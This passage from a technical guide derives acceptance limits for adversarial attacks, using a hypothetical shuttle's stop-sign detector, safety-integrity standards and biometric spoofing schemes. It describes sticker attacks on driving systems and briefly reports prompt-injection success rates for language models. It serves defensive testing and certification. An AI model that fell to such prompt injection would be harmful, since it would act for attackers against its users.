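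Even for the images it is normally used on, 8/255 is sometimes too large. ETSI defines a perturbation as a "semantically meaningless modification", so the right answer should stay the same. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model. They estimated that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of attacked images. In one example, people no longer recognised a horse as a horse, so a model that still answered "horse" would get credit for an answer most people would reject. The human study was small, but it is a good reason not to require 100% accuracy at this budget.

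### What the strongest defended models achieve

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models from RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, with ordinary models without adversarial training. The table shows the most robust model for each test as of July 2026. The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, so better models may exist elsewhere.

| Test | Budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean |
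|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per colour value | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per colour value | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The best ImageNet model has a robust accuracy of just over 62%. Some of its errors occur even without an attack, but the attack also makes it misclassify about 21% of the images it gets right when clean. The figure for CIFAR-10 is about 20%. A provider who promises 99% robust accuracy on a comparable task should expect an assessor to doubt the test.

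More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, close to their estimate of human performance. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take roughly 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then in use.

Defended models also make more mistakes on clean images. The best defended ImageNet model is 12.2 points less accurate on them than the best ordinary one, but part of that gap comes from the two models' different designs. Bunzel compared each defended ImageNet model with an ordinary model of the same design and found an average loss of 8.5 points.

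A loss of that kind can outweigh the benefit. Suppose, using invented figures, that the shuttle makes 10,000 approaches a year, ten to a sign with a sticker. A defence cuts misses on stickered signs from 20% to 5% but raises misses on clean signs from 0.1% to 0.5%. It prevents 1.5 misses a year and causes about 40. The loss isn't inevitable, though. In the *REAP* tests, after training on stickers, two of the three detectors missed fewer clean signs and the third missed more. An acceptance criterion for attacks should therefore come with a limit on errors on clean inputs.

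For language models under prompt injection, the attacker's budget consists of where they can place text and how many attempts they get. Attack success rates in the 2026 studies described earlier ran from under 5% to over 40%, but the studies used different tasks and attacks, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences. Testers also need to check that the model still does its job, since a model that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of zero. According to Talluri, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, completed 69% of tasks in one test without an attack and 45% under attack.

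### From missed frames to missed stops

An attack can often fool a detector without making the vehicle run a stop sign. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues filmed stickered stop signs from 45 metres down to 4 and measured how often each detector missed them. They then fed those miss rates into a simulated vehicle with its own tracking, planning and braking, and ran five combinations of attack and detector ten times at each of three speeds. The best attack had a success rate of 71.2% against the detector alone, but none of the five combinations made the vehicle run the sign.

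Part of the explanation is how the 71.2% was calculated. It is the miss rate averaged over nine stretches of road. Without the sticker, the same average is about 66%, because that detector never detected the sign beyond 20 metres, so the sticker added only about five points. The vehicle also had many chances to detect the sign, and always did so in time to brake.

This is only partly reassuring, because the attacks had been designed to fool only the detector. The same researchers then designed stickers to fool the whole driving system, accounting for the vehicle's braking and how large the sign looks at each distance. The share of tests in which the vehicle ran the sign rose by around 70 percentage points. A system-level test can therefore be as misleading as a component test if its attacks are designed for the detector alone.

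Wang and colleagues, whose tests on commercial cars came up earlier, proposed a formula for the effect of a car's memory. If the car can first see the sign from distance *d*, travels at speed *v*, and needs time *t* to detect and remember it, it gets *m* = *d*/(*vt*) chances. The sticker has to work at every one:

$$P(\text{hidden throughout}) = h_1 \times h_2 \times \dots \times h_m$$

Each *h* is the share of frames in which the sticker hides the sign on that stretch of road. Against a detector the attacker knew completely, one attack hid the sign in 87.1% of frames on average, but the formula gave 45.1% for the whole approach. The formula gave 6.6% for a second attack that averaged 56.8%, and 5.2% for a third that averaged 47.5%.

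These lower figures can be too optimistic for a vehicle that has to stop, because the formula counts a detection as a failed attack even if it comes in the last few metres. The 87.1% attack was weakest between 5 and 10 metres from the sign, hiding it in 56.6% of frames. But in the 2023 simulation, a car at 30 mph needed about 15 metres to brake, so detecting the sign at 10 metres would have been too late. Between 15 and 30 metres, the attack hid the sign in at least 99.2% of frames in every distance band. Counting only those distances, its success rate is about 99%, rather than 45%.

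Multiplying the shares also assumes that the frames are independent, but a sticker that works in one frame will probably work in the next, since the light and angle have hardly changed. Counting outcomes over whole approaches is safer than calculating them from individual frames.

Errors in one component can also cause a higher error rate in the whole system. Suppose the shuttle's software accepts a sign only after detecting it in three consecutive frames, to avoid braking for reflections. A sticker that hides the sign in every third frame has a 33% success rate against the detector, but the shuttle never accepts the sign.

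Robustness should therefore be measured at system level whenever other parts of the system can correct, retain or amplify a component's errors. A component measure is enough when the component's output itself does the harm, as when a children's video filter lets a violent clip through. Tests of the shuttle's detector alone shouldn't be used to decide whether the shuttle passes, but they are still worth running during development because they are cheap and help engineers find the cause of a failure.

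### The shuttle's threat model and definition of success

For the shuttle, these choices lead to the following threat model. The figures are invented, and a real provider would need evidence for each.

| Part | Assumption | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hide a stop sign from the shuttle | A missed sign can put it in the path of crossing traffic |
| Sticker | One flat printed sticker, in any pattern and position, covering at most 10% of the sign | Staff who inspect the route reliably notice larger ones |
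| Light | Daylight | The shuttle doesn't run at night |
| Distance | 40 to 10 metres from the stop line | The camera can read the sign from 40 metres, and the shuttle needs 10 to stop |
| Knowledge | The attacker knows the model and its defences | Secrets leak, and the provider can't take them back |
| Preparation | Unlimited attempts on a copy of the model | Computing is cheap, and nobody would notice |

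On an octagonal sign 90 centimetres wide, 10% is slightly more than a sheet of A4 paper.

The stretch from 40 to 10 metres is the braking window. Its near end comes from the stopping distance, where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration:

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 20 km/h (5.56 metres per second), with a 0.4-second delay and braking of 2 metres per second squared, which is gentle enough for standing passengers, the stopping distance is 9.9 metres. If the operator raises the speed to 30 km/h, the stopping distance grows to about 21 metres, the window shrinks by more than a third, and the old test results no longer apply.

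The attack succeeds on an approach if the shuttle's planning software receives no stop sign at any point in the braking window:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attacked approaches with the sign missed throughout the window}}{\text{all attacked approaches}}$$

In the earlier example of 400 approaches, a sticker might hide the sign in 70% of frames but hide it throughout the window on only 12 approaches, a success rate of 3%. The denominator includes every attacked approach, including any where the shuttle might have missed the sign without a sticker, because the danger at the junction is the same. Testers should make the same number of approaches to a clean sign and report those misses separately.

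This definition relies on the shuttle keeping a detected sign in memory. One of the four cars that Wang and colleagues tested dropped the stop sign from memory once it was out of view. If a software update removed the shuttle's memory of signs, an attacker would need to hide the sign only near the end of the window, and the provider would have to change the definition and test again.

The opposite attack, a poster that makes the shuttle brake for a sign that isn't there, needs its own criterion. It is easier to carry out because one false detection is enough. Wang and colleagues applied their formulas to two attacks from the same earlier paper and got 45.1% for the hiding attack and 87.6% for the false-sign attack.

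Testers should also try stickers larger than the budget allows, covering perhaps 15% and 20% of the sign. If attacks succeed 3% of the time at 10% coverage but 40% of the time at 15%, the shuttle's safety depends on staff noticing a sticker only slightly over the limit, and the provider needs much better evidence that they will.

This measure excludes the map of permanent signs and the lidar. They can prevent a collision after the camera misses a sign, but including them would make a weak detector look strong on any route where the map is complete. Their contribution belongs in the calculation of how many missed signs are tolerable.

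## Deriving a limit from safety integrity levels

How many missed signs people can tolerate depends on what happens after the shuttle misses one. Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems such as emergency brakes, has an established method for deriving a limit on failures from a tolerable level of harm. The field's basic standard is IEC 61508. The method produces a numerical limit for the shuttle, but it was designed for equipment that fails by chance, and an attacker can violate several of its assumptions.

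### From tolerable risk to a SIL

Under IEC 61508, engineers take one hazard at a time. They estimate how often it would cause harm without a protective system and compare that with the frequency they are willing to tolerate. The safety function, which brings the equipment to a safe state or keeps it there, has to close the gap:

$$\text{chance of failure on demand} \le \frac{\text{tolerable frequency}}{\text{frequency without the function}}$$

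Suppose that the shuttle would injure somebody once every five years without its lidar brake, and that one injury every 1,000 years is tolerable. These figures are invented, like all the shuttle's figures. The brake has to reduce the frequency of injuries by a factor of 200, so it may fail at most 0.5% of the times the shuttle needs it. If a lower speed had already cut the frequency to once every 20 years, a factor of 50 would be enough, and the brake could fail at most 2% of the time.

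The safety integrity level, or SIL, is the band in which the result falls. IEC 61508 has one scale for functions needed no more than once a year and another for functions in frequent or continuous use.

| SIL | Needed at most once a year: average chance of dangerous failure per demand | Needed more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
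| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The lidar brake would need SIL 2 in the first case and SIL 1 in the second.

The tolerable frequency has to come from outside the table. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), lists four principles that engineers use to set it. ALARP requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. GAMAB, from French railways, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. PRB, a positive risk balance, requires an automated vehicle to cause less harm overall than human drivers do. MEM, minimum endogenous mortality, compares the added risk with the death rate of the age group least likely to die. Only MEM comes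 with a customary figure, which in railway practice is about one death per 100,000 people exposed for a year. Functional safety therefore also relies on a value judgement to set the tolerable frequency, but the rest of the calculation is arithmetic that an assessor can check.

### Random failures and design faults

The bands apply to random hardware failures. Engineers can't predict when a relay will stick or a memory chip will fail, but they know from service records roughly how often this happens, and one relay's failure usually doesn't affect another.

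Software fails because of mistakes in its design, not wear, and it fails again whenever the same conditions return. Engineers call this a systematic failure, and only a change to the design, or to the way people build or use the product, will remove it. For such failures, IEC 61508 recommends development techniques rather than a calculated failure rate. It recommends more techniques, and recommends them more strongly, as the SIL rises. From SIL 2, it highly recommends tests that run every statement in the program. From SIL 3, the tests should also take every branch, and at SIL 4 they should show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A developer who skips a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission.

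A sticker that makes a neural network miss a stop sign exposes a systematic failure. In the same light and from the same distance, the network will miss that sign again, in every shuttle that runs the same software. Adversarial robustness therefore falls under IEC 61508's requirements for systematic failures, which don't include failure rates.

Its software techniques don't fully apply to AI systems either. An annex to TR 5469 reviews each technique and finds that most still apply, but those that examine the internal structure of code work well only for supporting software, such as mathematical libraries. A neural network typically has no branching statements, so a single photograph can run almost all of its code, and a tester could report 100% coverage without ever testing the network on an adversarial sticker.

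### The automotive counterpart

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and has its own grades, the automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) A to D. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales: how badly it could hurt people, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how well the driver or others could avoid that harm. The worst rating on all three gives ASIL D. Each step down on any scale lowers the result by one grade, until ordinary quality management is enough.

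Missing a stop sign would probably rate ASIL D, because a collision with a crossing car could kill someone, the shuttle passes junctions all day, and its passengers can't brake. But the exposure scale measures how often the shuttle is at a junction, not how often somebody attacks a sign.

ISO 26262 also sets target failure rates for its grades, below 10⁻⁸ an hour for ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ for B and C, with no target for A. As in IEC 61508, these targets cover random hardware failures, and for software the standard recommends techniques according to the grade. The standard deals with malfunctions, but a network that misses a sign with stickers on it is working as its developers built it. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers vehicles that are unsafe without any malfunction, for example because a sensor performs poorly in fog, but it excludes cybersecurity threats. None of these standards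 contains a limit for attacks, so an engineer who wants one has to derive it from them.

### A limit for the shuttle

The same backwards calculation works for attacks if the chain of events is spelled out. Somebody puts a sticker on a sign and the shuttle approaches it. The network misses the sign throughout the braking window, which is how the threat model above defines a successful attack. The map and the lidar then fail to stop the shuttle, and crossing traffic hits it. Five quantities describe this chain:

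- *T* is the number of harmful events a year, per shuttle, that people will tolerate from this kind of attack.
- λ is the number of approaches a year to an attacked sign.
- *s* is the attack success rate.
- *q* is the chance that the second layer fails after the network has missed the sign.
- *c* is the chance that harm follows once both have failed.

The expected number of harmful events a year is λ × *s* × *q* × *c*. Keeping that at or below *T* gives the limit:

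$$s \le \frac{T}{\lambda \, q \, c}$$

Take *T* = 0.00001, or one harmful event in 100,000 years of running one shuttle. Let the shuttle meet two attacked signs a year, let the second layer fail 1% of the time, and let harm follow in 1% of the remaining cases. Then

$$s \le \frac{0.00001}{2 \times 0.01 \times 0.01} = 0.05$$

The attack may succeed on up to 5% of approaches. The table shows how far that depends on the assumptions.

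| Scenario | λ | *q* | *c* | Limit on *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional stickers, second layer works | 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5% |
| Ten times as many attacked approaches | 20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| Occasional stickers, attack also defeats the second layer | 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05% |

The limit for a stop sign can be as high as 5% only because *q* and *c* together reduce the danger by a factor of 10,000, so the evidence for those two numbers matters more than the evidence for *s*. If λ, *q* and *c* are each three times worse than the provider believes, the limit drops from 5% to about 0.19%.

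The formula can also result in no robustness requirement at all. With these values of *q* and *c*, the limit exceeds 100% if the provider expects less than one attacked approach in ten years. An assessor who sees a high limit should first check whether the provider's estimate of λ is too low.

*T* covers only this kind of attack, so it can be only part of the overall residual risk. It also applies per shuttle, so a fleet of 1,000 shuttles that only just met it would average one harmful event a century. *T* happens to have the same numerical value as the customary figure for MEM, but MEM counts deaths per exposed person and *T* counts harmful events per shuttle, so one can't justify the other.

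IEC 61508 doesn't support converting these results to a SIL, so it wouldn't support a supplier who advertises a sign detector as "SIL 1 robust" because it passed a 5% limit. On the on-demand scale, 5% falls in the band for SIL 1, 0.5% in SIL 2 and 0.05% in SIL 3. But the shuttle reads stop signs all day, so the hourly scale would apply. Two attacked approaches a year at a 5% success rate make 0.1 missed signs a year. With 4,000 operating hours a year, that is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is too frequent for any SIL. Also, neither scale was meant for systematic failures.

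### Where the analogy breaks down

Unlike a relay, which fails at random, an attacker can choose which sign to target. Suppose that *q* is 1% because one stop sign in a hundred is temporary and isn't on the map. Averaged over all signs, the second layer works 99% of the time. An attacker who knows about the map will put the sticker on a temporary sign. The second layer never works there, because the sign isn't on the map and the lidar ignores a van that is only about to enter the junction. This defeats the second layer without any hacking, and the limit becomes 0.05%. If the attacker also picks a busy junction where *c* is 10%, the limit falls to 0.005%.

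The same applies to the sticker as to the one harmful pattern in a million described earlier. If a 5% success rate means that one sticker design in 20 works every time, the expected harm is 20 times what the provider calculated.

A sticker pattern that fools one shuttle's network will fool every copy of it, whereas a relay failure in one shuttle leaves the other 999 unaffected. TR 5469 notes that adversarial examples generally transfer well between different models, so the pattern may also work on a competitor's vehicle. Anyone who finds such a pattern can quickly share it online, putting every vulnerable vehicle at risk.

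That makes λ depend on *s*. Nobody bothers to print stickers that don't work. Suppose λ starts at 2 and rises by another 2 for every percentage point of success. At a success rate of 5%, the shuttle would meet 12 attacked signs a year and the expected harm would be six times *T*. To find the true limit, λ has to go into the formula as a function of *s*:

$$2\,(1 + 100s) \times s \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \le 0.00001$$

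The solution is about 1.8%, roughly a third of the original limit. The rate of increase is a guess, but the direction isn't.

The formula also multiplies *s* by *q*, which assumes that the two layers fail independently. But the map is useful only if the shuttle knows where it is, so someone who jams its satellite positioning while a sticker is in place could defeat both layers together. If one attack in ten did this, *q* would rise from 1% to about 11% and the limit would fall to 0.46%. Safety engineers call this common-cause failure. IEC 61508 has methods for estimating it in hardware, but they are based on experience with shared power supplies and damp cabinets. Adding a second neural network can't be relied on to solve the problem. TR 5469 suggests training redundant networks on different data, with different teams and sensors, but it also cites results in which such diversity failed to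 stop adversarial attacks.

### Using the formula anyway

These objections rule out one reading of the formula, in which λ × *s* is the shuttle's natural rate of missed signs. They are weaker if *s* is a conditional probability, the chance that the shuttle misses the sign given that an attacker with stated knowledge and means has put up the best sticker they can find. Testers can measure that without knowing how many attackers there are, but they have to search for the best sticker design and report its success rate, not the average over many designs.

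λ then depends on the number of attackers, for which nobody has good statistics. A provider can bound λ with a scenario instead of estimating it. If the shuttle passes each sign 20 times a day and staff clean every sign each night, one sticker accounts for at most 20 attacked approaches. Assuming one such day a year gives λ = 20. The provider still has to argue that one a year is enough, but people who run a bus route can judge that claim, unlike a claim that attacks occur at a rate of 0.3 a year.

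The shuttle could also report every permanent sign on its map that the camera missed, and the operator could inspect the sign before the next trip. A sticker on such a sign would then succeed about once before somebody found it, however effective it was.

The calculation should use the values of *q* and *c* that the attacker would choose. The resulting limit can be very demanding. A limit of 0.05%, for example, would take nearly 6,000 test approaches without a single miss. If road crews had to enter temporary signs in the map before putting them up, the weak spot would disappear and *q* would return to something like 1%. With λ bounded at 20, the limit would then be 0.5%, which a tester can check in about 600 approaches. Requiring crews to report their signs would also cost less than a tenfold improvement in the neural network.

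So 0.5% is a defensible limit for this shuttle if the operator keeps the map complete, removes stickers daily and can show that jamming the shuttle's positioning does not disable the map. If the operator can't keep the map complete, the limit is 0.05% or lower, and it may be wiser to keep the shuttle off any street with roadworks.

### Transferring the techniques instead

Another option is to borrow the SIL system's graded techniques instead of its failure rates. The *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2022), from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), takes this approach. It has seven "AI safety levels", the top four of which correspond to SIL 1 to 4. If a hazard could kill somebody, engineers carry out an ordinary IEC 61508 analysis, and the SIL they assign to the machine-learning component becomes its AI safety level.

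Under the guideline, machine-learning components are not expected to need safety integrity level 3 or 4. If the analysis results in either level, the engineers should redesign the whole system so that it depends less on the network. This rule is blunt but probably good. For the shuttle, it would mean strengthening the map and the lidar before seeking a better sign detector.

AIST sets three grades of requirements for stability, its term for correct behaviour on inputs outside the datasets, such as road signs with stickers on them. For the lowest safety levels, developers record what they did to stop the network from memorising its training data. At the next grade, they test with slightly altered inputs, preferably including adversarial examples. At safety level 1, the equivalent of SIL 1, and above, they must formally guarantee "a certain level of stability".

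The guideline doesn't fix the level of stability required in that last step, so the technique still lacks a threshold. Formal guarantees also cover stickers poorly, as the earlier comparison with a certified radius showed. For levels 2 to 4, the 2022 edition leaves the additional requirements for future work. AIST has since published a third edition in English, in January 2023, and a fourth in Japanese, in December 2023, so anyone using the scheme should check whether these fill the gap.

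Oiwa, who leads the AIST project, explains in *Quality Management for Machine Learning Systems* (2023) why conventional methods suit machine learning poorly. Safety engineers normally list the risks, assign a countermeasure to each and test the countermeasures separately. In a trained network, new training data meant to fix one risk can undo the fix for another. After the shuttle's developers train the network to resist stickers, they can't assume that it still works in glare.

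An annex of TR 5469 grades methods in a similar way. For low requirements, it lists general good practice such as cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from training. For medium requirements, it adds adversarial training and tests with adversarial examples. For high requirements, it adds formally checked training and an evaluation of the "maximum safe radius", the size up to which no alteration of the input changes the model's answer. The annex is informative, not binding, and it doesn't state how large the radius should be.

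The table below illustrates a possible graded scheme for physical attacks on a vehicle's cameras. It does not come from any standard. Level 1 is for networks whose errors could cause at most minor injury. Level 2 is for networks whose errors could kill, but which have an independent second layer that covers every case. Level 3 is for networks that are the only protection.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
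|---|---|---|---|
| Written threat model, with evidence for the budget | Required | Required | Required |
| Standard attack package on the test images | Required | Required | Required |
| Attack adapted to the network and its defences | Recommended | Required | Required |
| Trials with printed stickers and a moving vehicle | Recommended | Required | Required |
| Attack team independent of the developer | Optional | Recommended | Required |
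| Training on adversarial stickers | Optional | Recommended | Required |
| Attempt to defeat both layers with one attack | Not applicable | Required | Not applicable |
| Formal guarantee for small alterations | Optional | Optional | Recommended |
| New attacks tried every year in service | Recommended | Required | Required |

The shuttle would be at level 2 with a complete map and at level 3 without one. No level requires a formal guarantee, because no current certificate covers a sticker of realistic size, and requiring one would reward providers for proving something other than robustness to such stickers.

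A table like this avoids the dubious statistics, and assessors can verify most of it from records. Its weakness is that a network can be put through every row and still miss half the stickered signs. Software engineers accept that their techniques don't guarantee a result because they have decades of experience with them. Defences against adversarial examples have a much worse record. TR 5469 lists JPEG compression as a possible countermeasure, while warning that such transformations aren't always sufficient, and later tests broke older defences of that kind almost completely. A broken defence could seem acceptable for years because it is on a published list, so most of the rows above prescribe attacks and only one prescribes a defence. The scheme works best alongside a limit on *s*, with the table setting how hard the testers try and the formula setting what result is good enough.

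### Levels made for attackers

Security engineers have graded scales of their own, and these start from an attacker. IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, defines four security levels by whom the system must withstand:

- Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations.
- Level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation.
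- Level 3 covers sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and specialist knowledge of such systems.
- Level 4 covers the same sophistication with extensive resources and high motivation.

Each level requires certain controls but does not specify a success rate. At level 2, for instance, every user needs a separate login, and at level 3 anyone connecting from an untrusted network needs a second proof of identity.

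This is a better starting point than a SIL for deciding how strong an attack to assume. For the shuttle, level 1 might be a child with a sticker, level 2 someone who prints a pattern found online, and levels 3 and 4 people who design patterns for this particular network. A provider could then run the formula for each. If amateurs account for 20 attacked approaches a year and experts for one every five years, the limits are 0.5% for amateur attacks and 50% for expert ones. But an expert may post a design online, where amateurs can get it. The stricter limit should therefore apply to the stronger attack unless the provider has a good reason to expect experts to keep their work to themselves.

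The controls in IEC 62443 are less useful here, because a shuttle could satisfy every login rule at level 4 and still miss a sign with stickers on it. TR 5469 separates malicious inputs that break software, for example by overflowing its memory, from inputs that make a model give a wrong answer while the software runs correctly. It refers readers to IEC 62443 and similar standards for the first kind and describes existing standards as insufficient for the second.

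For road vehicles, ISO/SAE 21434 describes cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs) from 1 to 4 in an informative annex. Engineers can choose a CAL based on the severity of the possible harm and the attacker's route, with network attacks generally getting a higher level than those that need physical access. The CAL determines how thorough the security work must be, such as how deeply testers probe the system and how independent they are. An adversarial sticker is hard to place on this scale. The attacker has to be at the roadside, which suggests a low level, but never touches the vehicle and can share the design over the internet, which suggests a higher one.

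| Scale | What rises with the level | Rate attached |
|---|---|---|
| SIL (IEC 61508) | Risk reduction and strictness of techniques | Yes, for random hardware failures |
| ASIL (ISO 26262) | Strictness of techniques and hardware targets | Yes, for random hardware failures from ASIL B |
| AI safety level (AIST) | Work required on the machine-learning component | No |
| Security level (IEC 62443) | Strength of the attacker, and the controls required | No |
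| CAL (ISO/SAE 21434) | Thoroughness of the security work | No |

Of the safety and security scales, only the safety scales specify failure rates, and those rates exclude attacks. A provider who wants a numerical limit for attacks therefore has to combine an attacker model from security engineering with the failure-rate calculations used in functional safety.

### What ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers

TR 5469 was written to connect AI with functional safety, and its approach to acceptance criteria is the reverse of the formula's. TR 5469 divides an AI system into three stages, which are acquiring data, learning from it, and producing outputs. For each stage, developers choose desirable properties, such as robustness, and then find methods that address them. The acceptance criteria come from those methods and may include thresholds. An overall argument must then show that the criteria fit a general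 principle such as ALARP or MEM.

In one worked example, a warehouse robot uses a neural network to judge distances and stop before it hits somebody. To verify the network, developers set performance indicators for single pixels, whole images, sequences of images and the full dataset, but the example gives no values for them. In a second example, a car's cameras feed a neural network. The properties listed in this example include whether small perturbations, "malicious or not", can change the output. The example borrows terms from ISO 26262 but assigns the network neither an ASIL nor a failure limit.

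Building criteria up from the methods is risky because the methods determine what developers can measure, and the general principle enters only at the end, when it is easy to compromise. A passage on monitoring systems in service gives better support for a calculation like the shuttle's. It states that where developers can't prove a core function correct, they should derive acceptable failure rates from the failure rate goals of the whole system and give a justification. The report also advises developers to evaluate how an attack would affect safety before deciding how much protection is enough. It accepts that some systems need no protection if attackers could hurt only themselves, which might apply to a lawnmower attacked by its owner but not to a public shuttle.

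The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards, as a simple formula written by an engineer might. Class II can't meet them fully, but additional methods can make up the difference. Class III is technology for which nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. A second scale describes how the AI is used, from A1, where it can make decisions automatically within a safety-related system, to D, where it is so well separated that it can't affect safety.

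The shuttle's sign detector is an A1 use, and TR 5469 puts the similar camera network in its automotive example in Class II. That seems lenient for sticker attacks, because Class II assumes that known methods can reduce the risk far enough. In the road sign tests described earlier, even a detector trained on adversarial stickers missed about half the signs when the stickers covered 37% of the surface. Whether the shuttle's detector belongs in Class II or Class III therefore depends on the sticker size in the threat model and on the limit. A provider might make a case for Class II with a complete map and a limit of 0.5%, but the case would be hard to make if the network were the only protection.

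As a technical report, TR 5469 contains no requirements, but a successor that will contain them is being developed. BSI, the British standards body, explained in a proposal for that work that the general functional safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI, which makes AI hard for industry to adopt. ISO and IEC first planned a single Technical Specification, TS 22440. On 6 May 2024 they dropped that project and registered a new one for Part 1, on requirements. Part 2 will contain guidance and Part 3 examples.

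DIN says the requirements in Part 1 are to be used with the applicable functional safety standards, so they would supplement IEC 61508. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2 describes a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists, and includes "general considerations" on how security threats can affect safety. That wording suggests Part 2 is more likely to give advice on attacks than to set a limit. The series is still in development. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* records that comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. Road vehicles have a separate document on AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800, which matters mainly for the shuttle's assurance argument.

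## Borrowing a limit from a published scheme or a baseline

The shuttle's 0.5% limit is based on estimates of how often people attack signs and how often the map fails. A provider without good evidence for those estimates may prefer a published number, or one that an existing system already achieves. Each such number depends on which attacks were counted and how, so a provider that copies only the percentage can end up with a much weaker limit than it expected.

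### A test method for fake fingers and faces

A phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner has to reject a printed photograph of the owner's face or a gelatin copy of their fingerprint. Biometrics specialists call showing such a fake to the sensor a presentation attack. The standard test method, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), groups fakes by recipe. Gelatin casts made in the same way count as one type, whoever's fingerprint they carry. For a complete system, the main measure is an attack success rate for each type:

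$$\text{accept rate} = \frac{\text{fakes of one type that the system accepts}}{\text{all presentations of that type}}$$

ISO/IEC sets no limit, because the right balance between security and convenience depends on the application. It also warns that rates measured on one set of fake fingerprints don't carry over to another, and a tester could define tens of thousands of types by varying thickness, moisture, age and ingredients. A more skilled tester may get a higher rate from the same recipe, so two laboratories may not reproduce each other's figures.

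Averages can mislead too. In ISO/IEC's example, testers present ten types of fake 100 times each. One system detects 90% of the fakes, catching all of nine types and none of the tenth. Another detects 85% of each type. The first system is less secure despite its better average, because an attacker who learns about the tenth type will get in every time.

### FIDO's limits

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes signing in without passwords, adds the missing limits to its certification scheme. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) calls for an accredited laboratory to make 14 types of fake for each of 15 volunteers and present each fake ten times, for 150 tries per type. No type may succeed more than 15% of the time (22 tries) at the two lower certification levels, or 7% (10 tries) at the two higher levels.

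Software that compares a selfie with an identity document may accept at most 7% of tries with each type of fake and at most 4% of all 2,100 tries. A system that accepted ten fakes of each type would meet the first limit, but its 140 acceptances would exceed the 84 allowed overall.

FIDO classes six of the 14 types as Level A. A layperson can prepare these within a day using ordinary equipment. One example is a printout of a photo from social media. The other eight types, such as a paper mask or a video of the person blinking, are Level B and take up to a week and some skill to prepare. The laboratory tailors four of these eight to the product's technology. The test leaves out Level C, which includes silicone masks.

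The 7% applies to one complete attempt to get in, and an attacker may make several. FIDO caps remote face checks at five attempts but recommends that laboratories turn off the cap during testing. If the attempts were independent, an attacker with a 7% chance on each would have about a 30% chance of getting in within five.

FIDO also compares the raw count of accepted fakes with the limit, without requiring statistical confidence. Even if all 150 tries were independent, a tester who saw ten successes could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 11%. FIDO is stricter about ordinary errors, such as rejecting the real owner, and requires the upper end of an 80% confidence interval to be under the limit.

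Any attack test would benefit from the rule that the vendor must set the system's sensitivity before testing and keep that setting when measuring both how often the system accepts fakes and how often it rejects owners. Otherwise the vendor could pass the attack test with a setting so strict that it would lock owners out of their own phones.

### Android's limits

Google's rules for Android phones also contain a 7% limit, but it means something different. Google sorts fingerprint and face readers into three classes by how often fakes fool them. The table shows the maximum rates in Google's guidance as of July 2024. Manufacturers should check them against the current Compatibility Definition Document, which sets the binding requirements.

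| Class | All fakes together | Level A fakes | Level B fakes | Any single type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (strongest) | 7% | 7% | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% |

Class 3 allows one type of fake to succeed 40% of the time if the other types bring the average down enough, although Google strongly recommends at most 7% for every type. A phone with that 40% rate would fail FIDO's higher levels.

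The two schemes also calculate the acceptance rate differently. Suppose a tester presents a fake 150 times, and the phone fails to capture a usable image on 50 of those tries and accepts the fake on 10. FIDO includes the 50 failed captures in the denominator, so the rate is 6.7%, which passes a 7% limit. Android excludes them, so the rate is 10%.

Android's procedure for finding the worst case is better than its limit for a single type. Testers first move the fake face around the camera in 10-degree steps to find the position that unlocks the phone most reliably, then run the test from there. The shuttle's testers could do the same with the position of the sticker and the angle of the sun. Android's statistics are looser, because the guidance recommends a margin of error of five percentage points. A phone with a measured rate of 7% could therefore have a true rate from 2% to 12%.

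The Android Developers Blog (2018) explained that Google began measuring how often fakes succeed because the older error rates don't account for an active attacker. At first, a 7% success rate for fakes was the only line between strong and weak biometrics. According to Biometric Update's *Android P to require 7 percent FAR standard for authentication*, weak ones could unlock a phone but not authorise payments. Publishing the limit gave critics a specific number to dispute, and Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reported the view that protection would need a rate closer to 1% to count as strong.

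### Copies and computed patterns

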